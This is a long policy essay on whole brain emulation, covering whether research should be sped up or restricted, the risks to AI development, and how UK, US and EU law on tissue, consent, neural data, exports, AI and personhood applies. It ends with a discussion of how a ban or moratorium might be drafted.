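A ban on scanning alone would be the most convenient for a regulator to write, but it would leave work on functional models free to continue, and scanning would then become the last step. If Eckersley and Sandberg are right about the order, that sequence is less safe than one in which scanning comes earlier.

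### Who controls the processors

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. If owners can enforce their rights over processor time, emulation appears comparatively safe, because anyone who wants a million copies has to pay for the computing to run them. If processor time is easy to steal, an emulation or its owner could multiply on other people's machines, and governments could no longer tell how many emulations a rival had. Eckersley and Sandberg expect that this would destabilize relations between states.

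Their advice on openness also depends on whether computers are secure. With secure computers, publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer, plausibly in part because no single group would have a monopoly. If computers are deeply insecure, publication might give the technology to whoever is best at breaking in. They think there are some arguments for the more hopeful view, so they tentatively recommend open research.

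Defenders have a hard job, however. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages for attackers, and some for defenders. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose the target, time and goal, while a defender has to keep systems running reliably and deal with more bureaucracy. Hospitals and local utilities have often been slow to adopt even ordinary precautions. AI tools could make it worthwhile to attack organizations that were previously too small to target.

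The size of early emulations would give them some protection from theft. Each would need a large cluster of closely linked processors, so a thief couldn't run one on a million scattered office computers and would have to take over most of a data center without its owner noticing. This protection weakens as computers improve, which is another reason to worry about delay, unless security improves faster than hardware.

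### Partial emulations in the hands of AI developers

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic object to emulation research because of what it would produce before a human emulation was finished. They accept that a finished emulation could be a great benefit, since it would start with a human being's values and might help protect everyone else from dangerous AI.

Neuroscientists gain access to the brain piece by piece, because some structures are large and common while others are tiny and rare, and the processes that matter take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Laboratories will therefore be able to copy parts of a brain long before anyone can copy a whole person. A partial brain emulation does not have to think or speak, so an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count if it captured something that makes brains good at learning.

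AI developers could then use the part. Someone might enlarge the cortex of an emulated mouse many times over and train it on whatever task was profitable. The result could be very capable without having the values of a human or a mouse. On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be excellent, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of it would be harmful, and a typical research program that made progress would stop in that range.

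Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers who cannot measure how a neuron changes over hours may instead train their model until its behavior looks right. But finding a learning rule that works is easier than finding the one the brain uses. A model trained this way might pass for a particular person for 30 seconds and then drift as its artificial rules replaced the human ones. The training would have made the model more capable without making it much more like the person, and AI companies would have seen how to do the same.

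A careful project might try to avoid this by keeping everything secret until the end, but it would need many specialists for many years, and people who change jobs tend to take with them the knowledge that a method works. It might instead copy only the fast electrical activity and leave out plasticity, but then the emulation could not form lasting memories or develop new ideas, and it would be about as useful as a language model.

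The weak point is the claim that AI developers would find the parts useful, since little has passed from neuroscience into AI so far. Opponents of the research reply that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much. That could be true, but the only direct test is for the research to succeed, and by then a restriction would be too late. A second objection is that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, so a little extra would hardly matter. This objection has some force today, but it would have much less if governments halted AI development, because brain research would then supply new AI methods that the halt did not cover.

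### Is a connectome dangerous?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, is inclined to agree that a project aimed at human emulation would do harm by default. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring, and thinks some projects in that field are among the most worthwhile in the area.

Byrnes's reasoning treats the cortex separately from other parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, and that an AI developer would want to copy this method. But scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimeter of it in detail. A map of the entire brain would add little, especially since a snapshot does not show learning in progress.

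The innate drives come from a few thousand groups of neurons, many deep in the brain, each with a particular job, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories characterize perhaps ten of these groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first, and might eventually show how a brain comes to care about others. Byrnes believes that this knowledge could help people design a well-disposed AI, and that developers do not need it to build a powerful one, so it should do little to bring powerful AI closer.

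Byrnes's critics answer that a published connectome would make partial emulation easier for everyone, whatever its makers intended. They also argue that people in AI safety research have repeatedly accepted a small speed-up in the hope of a large gain in safety, and got mainly the speed-up. Funders failed to spot this at the time and might fail again. Byrnes thinks these failures justify a high standard of proof, but that someone still has to examine each project on its merits.

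A human connectome might also arrive too late to influence the design of advanced AI. Byrnes imagines a basic one in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short, and researchers would need further years to learn from it. He replies that slow projects have to start early, and that later researchers would still benefit.

Both sides think the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, so they see the danger in functional models of the brain rather than in maps of it. A restriction meant to keep this knowledge from AI developers would have to cover experiments on how neurons learn. Those experiments are ordinary neuroscience, and many of the people doing them have no interest in emulation.

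### A day sooner

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 analysis that supplied the hourly cost of an emulation, also estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. It expects AI of roughly human ability to arrive before emulation, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It quotes Schons, who said the first human emulation could be 20 to 50 years away and gave the late 2040s as an optimistic date. Even with help from advanced AI, the analysis expects the remaining work to take about a year or more, because nerve cells grown for experiments take one to three months to mature and a sensible team would test its methods on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it.

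The analysis estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would hasten AI by multiplying the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the ratio of the investment to a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. It puts that spending at $1–2 billion.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
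| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate is 3 percent of 7 percent of a year, which is 0.21 percent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The 3 percent comes from a list of major advances in AI. By the analysis's generous count, neuroscience accounts for about 20 percent of progress over AI's whole history, about 5 percent over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the last five. The most likely value for this share is zero, and the average is higher only because a surprise is possible.

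The calculation is rough, and its author made it with help from an AI model. More importantly, it assumes that a dollar spent on emulation affects AI about as much as a dollar spent on other computational neuroscience. People who fear partial emulations reject that assumption because emulation research aims directly at the brain's working rules, and they do not expect past experience to be a guide once that research begins to succeed.

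A different assumption gives a much larger answer. Suppose a $100 million project has a 1 percent chance of finding something that brings advanced AI forward by five years (both numbers are invented). The expected acceleration is 0.01 × 5 years, or about 18 days, more than 20 times the central estimate. That is still short compared with the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, but it is an average that includes a small chance of losing five years. Someone who thinks those years would make the difference between safe and unsafe AI could reasonably refuse to take that chance.

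The same analysis finds very little benefit from speeding up emulation. It estimates that $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That would help only if governments had halted AI development, emulations turned out to be useful for safety, and the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before they were ready. The analysis puts the chance of the first two conditions together at 1 percent and the third at 0.3 percent, and assumes that success would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is therefore about three in a million.

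The arguments for and against emulation research would both be strongest if a halt to AI were already in force. Emulation would have time to mature, so the benefit would be far larger than three in a million. But partial emulations would also be far more dangerous, because they could give new methods to anyone trying to evade the halt.

### Emulation as a platform for safer AI

The older case for speeding up emulation is more optimistic. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon starts from the premise that most ways of building a powerful AI would end badly, because an AI's goals could differ from ours far more than any human's do. Emulations, by contrast, would begin with human values, and people could design safeguards for them in advance because they already know a lot about humans.

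Her main argument is that fast emulations would give a country with a lead over its rivals more thinking time to design a safe AI. She says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country had a similar lead and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, its researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time. A developer without such a lead might cut corners to avoid losing the race.

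The 2026 figures reduce this considerably. They suggest that emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed on present hardware, because the processors have to exchange signals at every tiny time step of the simulation. A four-year lead would then be worth 20 years of thinking time, which is still useful, but the emulations would be so expensive that the leading country could get more hours of work by hiring more people. Faster emulations would need better hardware, and waiting for it would bring back the risk that emulations arrive suddenly.

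Salamon thinks the world would still be in danger after emulation arrived, because emulated researchers could build AI faster than biological ones, and a group of copies of one person could seize power. She thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome overall, but she is least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before AI. Emulation depends on progress in computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also bring brain-like AI closer.

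80,000 Hours is also unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good, though it is fairly confident that research on governing emulation could be important. Emulations might be easier to understand than other AI and might keep human motives, but humans can be cruel, and nobody knows how a digital environment would affect those motives. Data from brain scans might also lead to AI based partly on the brain without emulating one, which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds.

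The assessment also points out that if people go on to build more capable AI after emulation arrives, they will have to survive both transitions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the arrival of emulation carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the arrival of other AI a 30 percent risk. If emulation comes first and doesn't change the later risk, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, compared with 70 percent for AI alone. Developing emulation first would improve the odds of survival only if it lowered the later risk from 30 percent to below about 22 percent.

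That could happen if emulated researchers made real progress on AI safety, but not if they worked for competing companies and just sped up the race. 80,000 Hours concludes that working on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and believes the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The 2026 timing estimates make the second belief hard to hold, unless AI development stops.

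### Research that serves other ends

Most of the research that brings emulation closer is done for other reasons. An essay in Scientific American considers whether to hold it back. The essay sees a case for pausing neuroscience and imaging until people understand whether emulation is desirable, because emulations might displace biological humans and might not be conscious. But the same fields improve medicine, and imaging also helps with pollution monitoring and landmine detection. The essay concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, but that some lines of research may eventually need restriction.

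That conclusion is still sound, even though it comes from an essay written on the view that emulation might be centuries away, and most recent forecasts are shorter. Slowing all of neuroscience would certainly harm patients, and it would delay an uncertain technology by an unknown amount. There would be even less reason to do it if the 2026 estimates are right and advanced AI will arrive first anyway. A narrower restriction would harm patients less, but it would also delay emulation less, because much of the necessary knowledge would still come from medical research.

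### Which beliefs favor which policy

The case for restriction is strongest for someone who believes that AI developers could make good use of partial emulations, and that the resulting faster AI development would be dangerous. Someone who doubts this could still favor restriction because emulation adds a second dangerous transition, or because governments would use the extra time to write laws they otherwise wouldn't. Both have to accept that, after a delay, the first emulations may run on cheaper computers and arrive in larger numbers.

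The case for accelerating emulation rests on more assumptions than the case for slowing it. Other AI must be very dangerous, emulation must be able to arrive before it or during a halt in its development, emulations must be faithful enough to keep their human values, and the knowledge gained along the way must be of little use to AI developers. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument supports early emulation without most of these assumptions, but it depends on computers being secure enough to prevent mass theft of computing power, and it barely addresses whether emulation should come before other AI.

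Someone who expects advanced AI well before emulation, and thinks neuroscience contributes little to AI, has no strong strategic reason to fund emulation or to stop it. This position is the easiest to defend on present evidence, and it supports leaving the research alone while regulating what people do with running emulations. It would need rethinking if governments halted advanced AI, because emulation might then arrive first, and experiments on how neurons learn could become a way around the halt.

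## What does existing law already restrict?

Legislators wrote almost all the law that affects brain emulation for other purposes, such as regulating organ donation, drug trials or chatbots. This law is stricter about bodies than about software, so a human emulation project would meet most of its legal obstacles early on. For example, a company that could work in either the United States or England might want to emulate one volunteer, a woman with a terminal illness. It would have to obtain her brain, scan it, build a model with the help of recordings from other people and animals, and run the model.

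### Obtaining the brain

In the United States, state law governs body and organ donation, and most states have adopted some version of a model statute, the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. South Dakota's version, *An Act to adopt the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act*, defines an anatomical gift as a donation that takes effect after death for "transplantation, therapy, research, or education", which easily covers a brain given for emulation research. Nebraska's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes among the permitted recipients hospitals, organ procurement organizations and "any other appropriate person, for research or education". A startup could plausibly claim to qualify under that last category. The wording limits who may take the brain and for what purpose, but it sets no conditions on the information the recipient extracts from it.

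The UK's *Human Tissue Act 2004*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it a crime to remove or use tissue from a dead body for certain purposes without consent. One of these purposes is "research in connection with disorders, or the functioning, of the human body". The maximum penalty is three years in prison. A company would also need one license to remove a brain and another to store it. Doing either without a license carries the same maximum penalty. The Human Tissue Authority, the regulator created by the Act, tells hospital staff that donated brains may be retrieved only on licensed premises. If a coroner may need the body, nobody can act on the donor's consent until the coroner agrees, and the brain deteriorates in the meantime.

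The Act's consent requirements can be weak. It requires written, witnessed consent for public display and for "anatomical examination", which it defines as dissection to study the body's gross structure. Slicing a brain for an electron microscope falls outside that definition, so the volunteer could consent orally. If she had made no decision and appointed nobody to make one, a relative or even a "friend of long standing" could consent for her. These rules are reasonable for a tissue sample in a dementia study, but much less so for a procedure that might create another person with her memories.

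The consent rules have two gaps. They do not apply to imported bodies or tissue, so a laboratory in England could scan a brain removed abroad without permission, provided it held a license to store it. They also cover only the purposes listed in the Act, and cryonics, the freezing of a body in the hope of later revival, is not one of them. Law & Religion UK's *Regulation of cryonics in the UK* (2016) reports that in a 2016 case about a teenager who wanted to be frozen, the judge noted that the regulator had advised the hospital but had no formal remit. A company that preserved and scanned customers as a service, rather than to learn anything, might argue that the rules do not cover it either. The regulator would have a good argument that the first few attempts were research, since nobody could emulate a human brain without a great deal of research into how it functions.

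The UK Act does not cover the data the company gets from scanning the brain. It regulates "relevant material", meaning material that "consists of or includes human cells", and an image file has no cells. The company needs a license to remove and store the brain, but no separate license to scan it for research. The Act does make it a crime to hold someone's bodily material intending to analyze its DNA without consent, unless the results are for an excepted purpose. No equivalent offense covers the wiring of a brain, which could reveal far more about a person than their genome does.

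### Scanning someone who is still alive

A volunteer might prefer to be scanned before she dies, because dying damages the brain. Thomas Donaldson, a California mathematician and computer scientist with an inoperable brain tumor, made the same argument about cryonics around 1990. In Deseret News' *Terminally ill man's petition to have head frozen rejected*, he complained that under the legal criteria for death, "my brain could be entirely destroyed before I'm declared dead". He asked the courts to let others freeze him before he died. A lawyer for the state replied that Donaldson could shoot himself in the heart, but that it would be "murder one" if cryonics workers did it for him.

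In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), the California Court of Appeal expressed sympathy but held that Donaldson had no constitutional right to be frozen before death or to have help with suicide. It also held that Carlos Mondragon, who was going to help him, had no right to aid or encourage the suicide. Donaldson had relied on cases that let patients refuse life-sustaining treatment, but the court distinguished those from cases of self-inflicted deadly harm.

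A destructive scan of a living person would almost certainly get the same answer, since the people operating the equipment would cause the death. The company could argue that the volunteer survived as software, but the California statute that the court quoted makes this hard to sustain. Under the statute, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Even a judge who accepted that her brain's functions continued in a computer would find that her heart had stopped for good.

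Assisted-dying laws would help only with the timing of brain preservation. California's law allows a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug that a terminally ill patient takes herself, but it does not permit anyone to kill her by scanning her brain. A team could wait nearby and begin preservation as soon as she was legally dead.

In Britain even the planned death would be unlawful. The Scottish Parliament rejected an assisted-dying bill by 69 votes to 57 on 17 March 2026 (CMS, *End of the road?*, 2026). The bill for England and Wales fell at the end of the session after running out of time in the House of Lords (Matthew England, *The assisted dying bill*, 2026). A second attempt failed in September by 286 votes to 270 (Bone, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*, 2026), although MPs had backed a virtually identical bill by 314 to 291 a year earlier (Christian Today, *MPs vote against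 assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'*). These margins are narrow enough that the law could change, but both English bills concerned help for the dying, and neither would have made brain scanning a lawful way to provide it.

### Research ethics and the dead

American universities review most studies of people under the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations that defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher obtains information. If federal money or a university's own policy brings the project under the rule, the volunteer is a human subject while the company interviews her, tests her memory or records her brain activity. The definition no longer covers her after she dies, though many institutions still review work on donated bodies.

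The definition of a human subject as a "living individual" matters again when the emulation starts running. Researchers will question it, alter its inputs and watch how it responds, and the Common Rule regulates this kind of research when the subject is a person. An ethics board could decide that a working copy of a human mind is a living individual, but the drafters plainly meant biological people, and a company using its own money might never go before a board. In that case, the volunteer would have no protection as a research subject when the company scanned her or when it ran her emulation.

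Animal-research law also covers only biological animals. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects "any living vertebrate other than man and any living cephalopod", and the European Union's directive on laboratory animals is similar. The US Animal Welfare Act is unusual in covering some animals "live or dead", but it is still limited to warm-blooded animals and excludes laboratory rats and mice. In Britain, the company would need approval to put electrodes into a living mouse to learn how its neurons behave, but not to run an emulated mouse that might feel the same pain.

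These statutes also fail to cover the animals that researchers are closest to emulating, worms and fruit flies, which are neither vertebrates nor cephalopods. British ministers can extend the 1986 Act to living fruit flies and other invertebrates by order, without a new statute, but they could not extend it this way to a simulated fly because it is not an animal.

### Brain data

Several legislatures have recently passed laws on "neural data", but most of these laws would not cover a scan of brain structure because they concern activity. California's 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy law defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system. A connectome made from a preserved brain would fall outside this definition, even though it would describe the person's brain in great detail, because it records structure and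 a preserved brain has no activity to measure.

Colorado's law, passed a few months before California's, also covers measurements of nervous-system activity. It protects them as "biological data", a category limited to data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The MIND Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and recommend rules. The study would be a step toward federal protection but would not itself restrict anyone.

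A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record brain waves. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought one and objected that the company kept his recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them. Emotiv argued that it could use the data for research because it had removed his name, but the court held that this use needed his specific consent.

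If other courts took the same approach, volunteers could demand that a company delete the recordings of their brains, which would affect the second stage of an emulation project. But deletion might come too late, because once engineers have used a thousand people's recordings to set a model's parameters, deleting one person's files does not undo their effect on the parameters.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers only living people and lets member states set rules for the dead. In a country without such rules, the woman's scan would be unprotected unless it also revealed something about a living relative. Hacking laws would still punish a thief who broke into the company's computers and copied the scan, but they would treat the crime as data theft, even if the thief went on to run the copy.

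The broadest international text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted it in November 2025, according to a UNESCO brochure, and Smedley (2025) reports that it entered into force on 12 November. Despite this, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out that it is not legally binding, though UNESCO asks governments, research organizations and companies to take its provisions into account. It covers neurotechnology products from design to disposal. A government could draw on it when writing rules for recording volunteers' brains, but the Recommendation itself does not give anyone a right to sue or give regulators the power to stop a scan.

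### Exporting the equipment

The United States has spent eight years considering export controls on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read the brain's activity or send signals into it. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, named them as a technology it might restrict, and it received about 13 comments on them. In October 2021 it asked the public for more comments, in particular on whether the devices could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

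Under the statute, the government must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop the technology spreading. If it imposes controls, it must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo. Respondents to the earlier consultation warned that strict American rules would push research to countries without them, and that the technology was already available abroad. Companies and universities repeated these warnings in the new round, though Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022) reports that some thought narrow controls, agreed with other countries, might work.

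No specific control seems to have followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still assessing the question in 2023, when it announced a conference on it. A broader rule on emerging technologies, which might cover "human-machine interfaces", was pending in June 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News (2026) called its published scope too vague to interpret. There is also pressure to develop brain-computer interfaces rather than restrict them. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology and national security, criticizes the lack of a national strategy for these devices and the absence of an implantable one on the US market.

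General export law already has some effect on emulation research, even without a rule specific to it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 million penalty for export violations* (2026) describes a company that sold neural recording systems to buyers in China without the required licenses. These systems use electrodes in animals' brains to record individual neurons firing, which provides data a laboratory needs to build a functional model. The sales were violations because the buyers were on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with controlled items without a license. The same sale to an unlisted laboratory might have been legal.

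Even a strict control on brain-computer interfaces would not cover most of the work involved in whole-brain emulation. The Bureau describes these interfaces as a direct pathway between a brain and an external device, with information flowing both ways. That description doesn't fit an electron microscope imaging a slice of dead tissue, or the finished emulation. A control would slow the recording of living brains, but it would mostly affect people developing treatments for paralysis.

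### Does AI law cover an emulation?

AI law is the obvious place to look for rules about running an emulation, since an emulation is a computer program that behaves intelligently. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions or predictions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The emulated volunteer would run on a machine, act on her own, and turn what she heard into decisions, so a court would probably find that she fits the definition. Her makers could object that she was copied from nature and not designed, but they would have designed the software that runs her.

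If it does, its requirements depend on how people use her. Suppose the company rents her out to sort job applications. The Act counts that as a high-risk use and, to protect the applicants, imposes duties on record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It does not address whether she agreed to the work, or whether her owner may erase her memory of it every evening.

The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would cover the early test runs, when an emulation is most likely to be confused or suffering. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which would cover a government's copies of loyal soldiers.

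The strictest AI rules apply only to the largest models, which legislators have identified by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Most of an emulation's parameters would come from measuring a brain instead of from training. Its developer would do some training, for example to infer a synapse's strength from its appearance, but that might need far less computing than either threshold.

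Suppose a running emulation has 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and the computer performs 1,000 operations per synapse per simulated second (the 1,000 is an invented figure). At natural speed, the emulation would use about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would pass 10²⁵ operations after roughly nine months and 10²⁶ after about seven years, but none of them would count as training in the usual sense. A regulator might argue that an emulation with plasticity is always training because it is always learning. Under that interpretation, a person's copy would become a regulated model within its first year, which surely nobody intended.

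California's law also requires a model to be a "foundation model", which must have been trained on a broad data set. A single person's brain, however detailed the scan, is hardly a broad data set. The EU rule is more flexible, because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The Commission could therefore apply the rules to a commercially important emulation, but only if it was willing to classify a copy of a human being as a general-purpose AI model.

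### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for software. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects, among other things. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

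Legislators passed most of these laws in response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, or to chatbots. They probably never considered whether a copied human mind is artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an emulated person would argue that the client's intelligence is natural and only the hardware is artificial. The state would reply that an emulation is a program like any other, and could add that a computer is an inanimate object. The state has the better case under the present wording. The emulated person also could not sue, so the lawyer would first have to find someone entitled to bring the case.

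The original woman is legally dead, so her estate would pass to her heirs and the emulation would inherit nothing. The emulation could not sign an employment contract or open a bank account. If the company deleted her, the law would treat this as a business disposing of its own data. If an outsider deleted her, the company could claim damages for the loss.

The anti-personhood laws don't prevent a state from protecting emulations in other ways. Animals are not legal persons in any of these states, but cruelty to them is still a crime. A legislature could similarly forbid cruelty to emulations, or require a company to stop when an emulation refused to go on, without giving emulations the right to vote or own a house. The laws would be a serious obstacle only to rules that require an emulation to act for herself, such as a right to enforce her own consent in court. Some people would welcome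 that obstacle because it would also stop a political party from registering a million copies of an emulation as voters.

### The gaps

No jurisdiction is publicly known to regulate brain emulation by name. In both countries, the imagined company could lawfully scan a brain it had obtained with proper consent. It could then store and copy the data and run the emulation in private, all without a time limit. It would have no further legal duties until it offered the emulation's services to the public, and it would owe those duties to its customers.

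Ministers could close some of the gaps in British law quickly. They can add purposes to the Human Tissue Act's consent rules and activities to its licensing system by secondary legislation, which both Houses of Parliament must approve but cannot usually amend. They could use this power to require a license for scanning a whole human brain at synaptic resolution, or to cover companies that scan customers as a service. The power is much less suitable for regulating emulation software, since the Act is about human tissue. In the United States, each state would have to amend its own law on anatomical gifts, or Congress would have to pass a new law. Rules for running an emulation would need new legislation almost everywhere, starting with a definition of what is being regulated.

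## How could a ban or moratorium be written, and have similar bans held?

Existing law regulates almost nothing that happens after the brain is scanned, so a legislature that wanted to stop brain emulation would have to write a new prohibition. It would have few examples to copy. The closest published proposals concern conscious machines, computers made with living neurons, and brain implants, and only the one about conscious machines would clearly cover an emulation.

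### The nearest proposals

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, asks for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" the emergence of consciousness in machines. He fears suffering on an enormous scale, but his case depends just as much on ignorance. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or an account of suffering that applies to hardware as well as to animals, so the risk is impossible to calculate. He considers it unethical to run a risk of that size blindly. The 2050 date is provisional, since Metzinger also wants a research program on artificial suffering whose results could end the moratorium early, extend it or narrow it to certain kinds of machine.

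Metzinger's wording would cover most work on running emulations. Sandberg's argument that copying a brain's causal structure may also copy its capacity for pain is well known in the field, so a team emulating a mouse or a human would struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk. A team that believed consciousness requires living tissue might still make that claim, and a court would then have to decide whether "knowingly" refers to the team's own beliefs or to what informed people generally think. It is less clear whether the wording covers scanning. In a fuller statement of his thesis, Metzinger includes research that risks consciousness "indirectly and knowingly", and a strict regulator might apply that phrase to a project that scans a human brain for others to emulate.

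Metzinger also suggests how the moratorium might eventually become narrower. In his analysis, a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that it experiences as bad, and cannot step back from those states and recognize them as mere representations. He does not claim that these conditions are sufficient, but he thinks that blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. Engineers who design an AI from scratch might be able to leave one out. But a faithful emulation of a human who meets all four conditions will also meet them, if it is conscious at all, and leaving one out would mean altering the person. An amended moratorium could therefore exempt many kinds of AI while still covering emulation.

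A fixed end date is a particular disadvantage for emulation because computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every 2.5 years, as in the earlier example, a dollar will buy nearly 800 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2026. Laboratories that had waited could all start in the same year, with hardware that could run many emulations.

Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, support Metzinger's proposed moratorium but note that it doesn't define when it would begin, how long it needs to last or which research it covers. It also doesn't specify which discoveries would justify changing its scope, ending it before 2050 or extending it. They do not try to resolve these questions fully, but suggest that governments and funders start by restricting money for projects whose stated goal is conscious AI, and perhaps also for work on machines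 with models of themselves or with good and bad feelings.

They expect such a narrow ban not to provoke a race, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. That reasoning does not apply to emulation, because survival after death and skilled workers whose only expense is computer time are obvious attractions, however distant. Exit conditions are also difficult to set. A moratorium that ends when researchers can test for consciousness needs a test that developers cannot manipulate, and Fernandez and colleagues warn that a laboratory could build a model to fail the test and escape regulation.

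*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says that Metzinger's argument for a moratorium, as he formulated it, is unsound because of a category error. A legislature that sided with Metzinger would still need a definition of artificial consciousness that a court could apply, and neither philosophers nor scientists have agreed on one.

A separate proposal would ban commercial, military and consumer uses of computers that contain living neurons worldwide, while allowing carefully regulated research. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells machines that combine human neurons with silicon chips and rents out access to them online. The ban would have no end date and no condition for lifting it. One reason given is that human neurons certainly can support experience, whereas nobody knows whether silicon can. Another is that an industry is much easier to stop before it has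 customers and lobbyists. The proposer is highly confident that early action is necessary, but much less certain that it should be a global ban.

This ban would not cover emulations, because they contain no living cells. The proposer acknowledges that a rule about human tissue might reinforce the idea that only biological minds deserve protection. The ban's division between research and commerce could still be useful for emulation. A laboratory could run an emulated person to study it, but nobody could hire it out. This would deal with forced labor and falling wages, but not with suffering in failed test runs, because those would happen in the laboratory.

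Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, propose keeping brain implants without a medical purpose off the market. The moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would last until experts have developed and tested a "Mental Impact Assessment", a study of how a device affects thought and emotion in realistic use, and until the effects are better understood and regulators have effective institutions. For children, they want a ban on implantable consumer devices unless someone can show that the devices are largely free of risk. They admit that meeting the conditions may take years, and that a moratorium can become ethically problematic if it freezes the existing situation while no one works to resolve the concerns.

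This proposal would not cover scanning a dead brain or running a model of one. It might slightly slow the second stage of emulation, because companies that sell implants could otherwise collect recordings from many healthy people. Bublitz and colleagues quote one manufacturer's plans for "population-level neural data collection". They also describe a drafting mistake from 2022, when the European Union put non-medical brain stimulators that work from outside the skull into its highest risk class. The rule also covered stimulators used only for research, and neuroscientists objected strongly.

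### What should trigger the ban?

A workable ban would have to rely on something easier to observe than consciousness, because a company's lawyers need to be able to determine whether a model is illegal before anyone starts it. The obvious candidates are the species being emulated, the number of neurons, the model's fidelity and the developer's purpose.

Species is the easiest to establish, because laboratories keep records of where tissue came from. A ban limited to humans would allow emulated mice, which will probably be the first emulations with a serious claim to protection. A ban covering all vertebrates would include mice and fish, roughly as British animal-research law does for living animals. Some models would not clearly belong to any species. A human emulation will probably combine human wiring with rules for how neurons behave that were learned from mice, and an AI developer might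 enlarge an emulated mouse cortex until it no longer resembled any animal's. The law could define the species by the scanned tissue, but developers could then avoid the ban by generating the wiring artificially.

A threshold based on neuron count could miss a copy of a person's mind and still cover harmless models, although it sounds more objective. About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. A few people have been born without a cerebellum. They have trouble walking and speaking, but no one doubts that they are people. If the law set the threshold at 80 billion neurons, a developer could leave out the cerebellum and legally run a copy of someone's mind with about 17 billion. The same threshold would cover the Fudan University simulation, which did not copy any person's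 wiring. A threshold low enough to include a mouse would also cover many harmless models, including ordinary AI systems if the law did not define "neuron".

Fidelity to the brain comes closest to what makes an emulation different from other software, but the field has no agreed test for it. A statute would therefore have to use a substitute such as plasticity. Because most brain simulations today leave plasticity out, a ban on whole-brain models that include it would affect very little current research. An emulation without plasticity could not form lasting memories, so it would be a poor replacement for a human worker.

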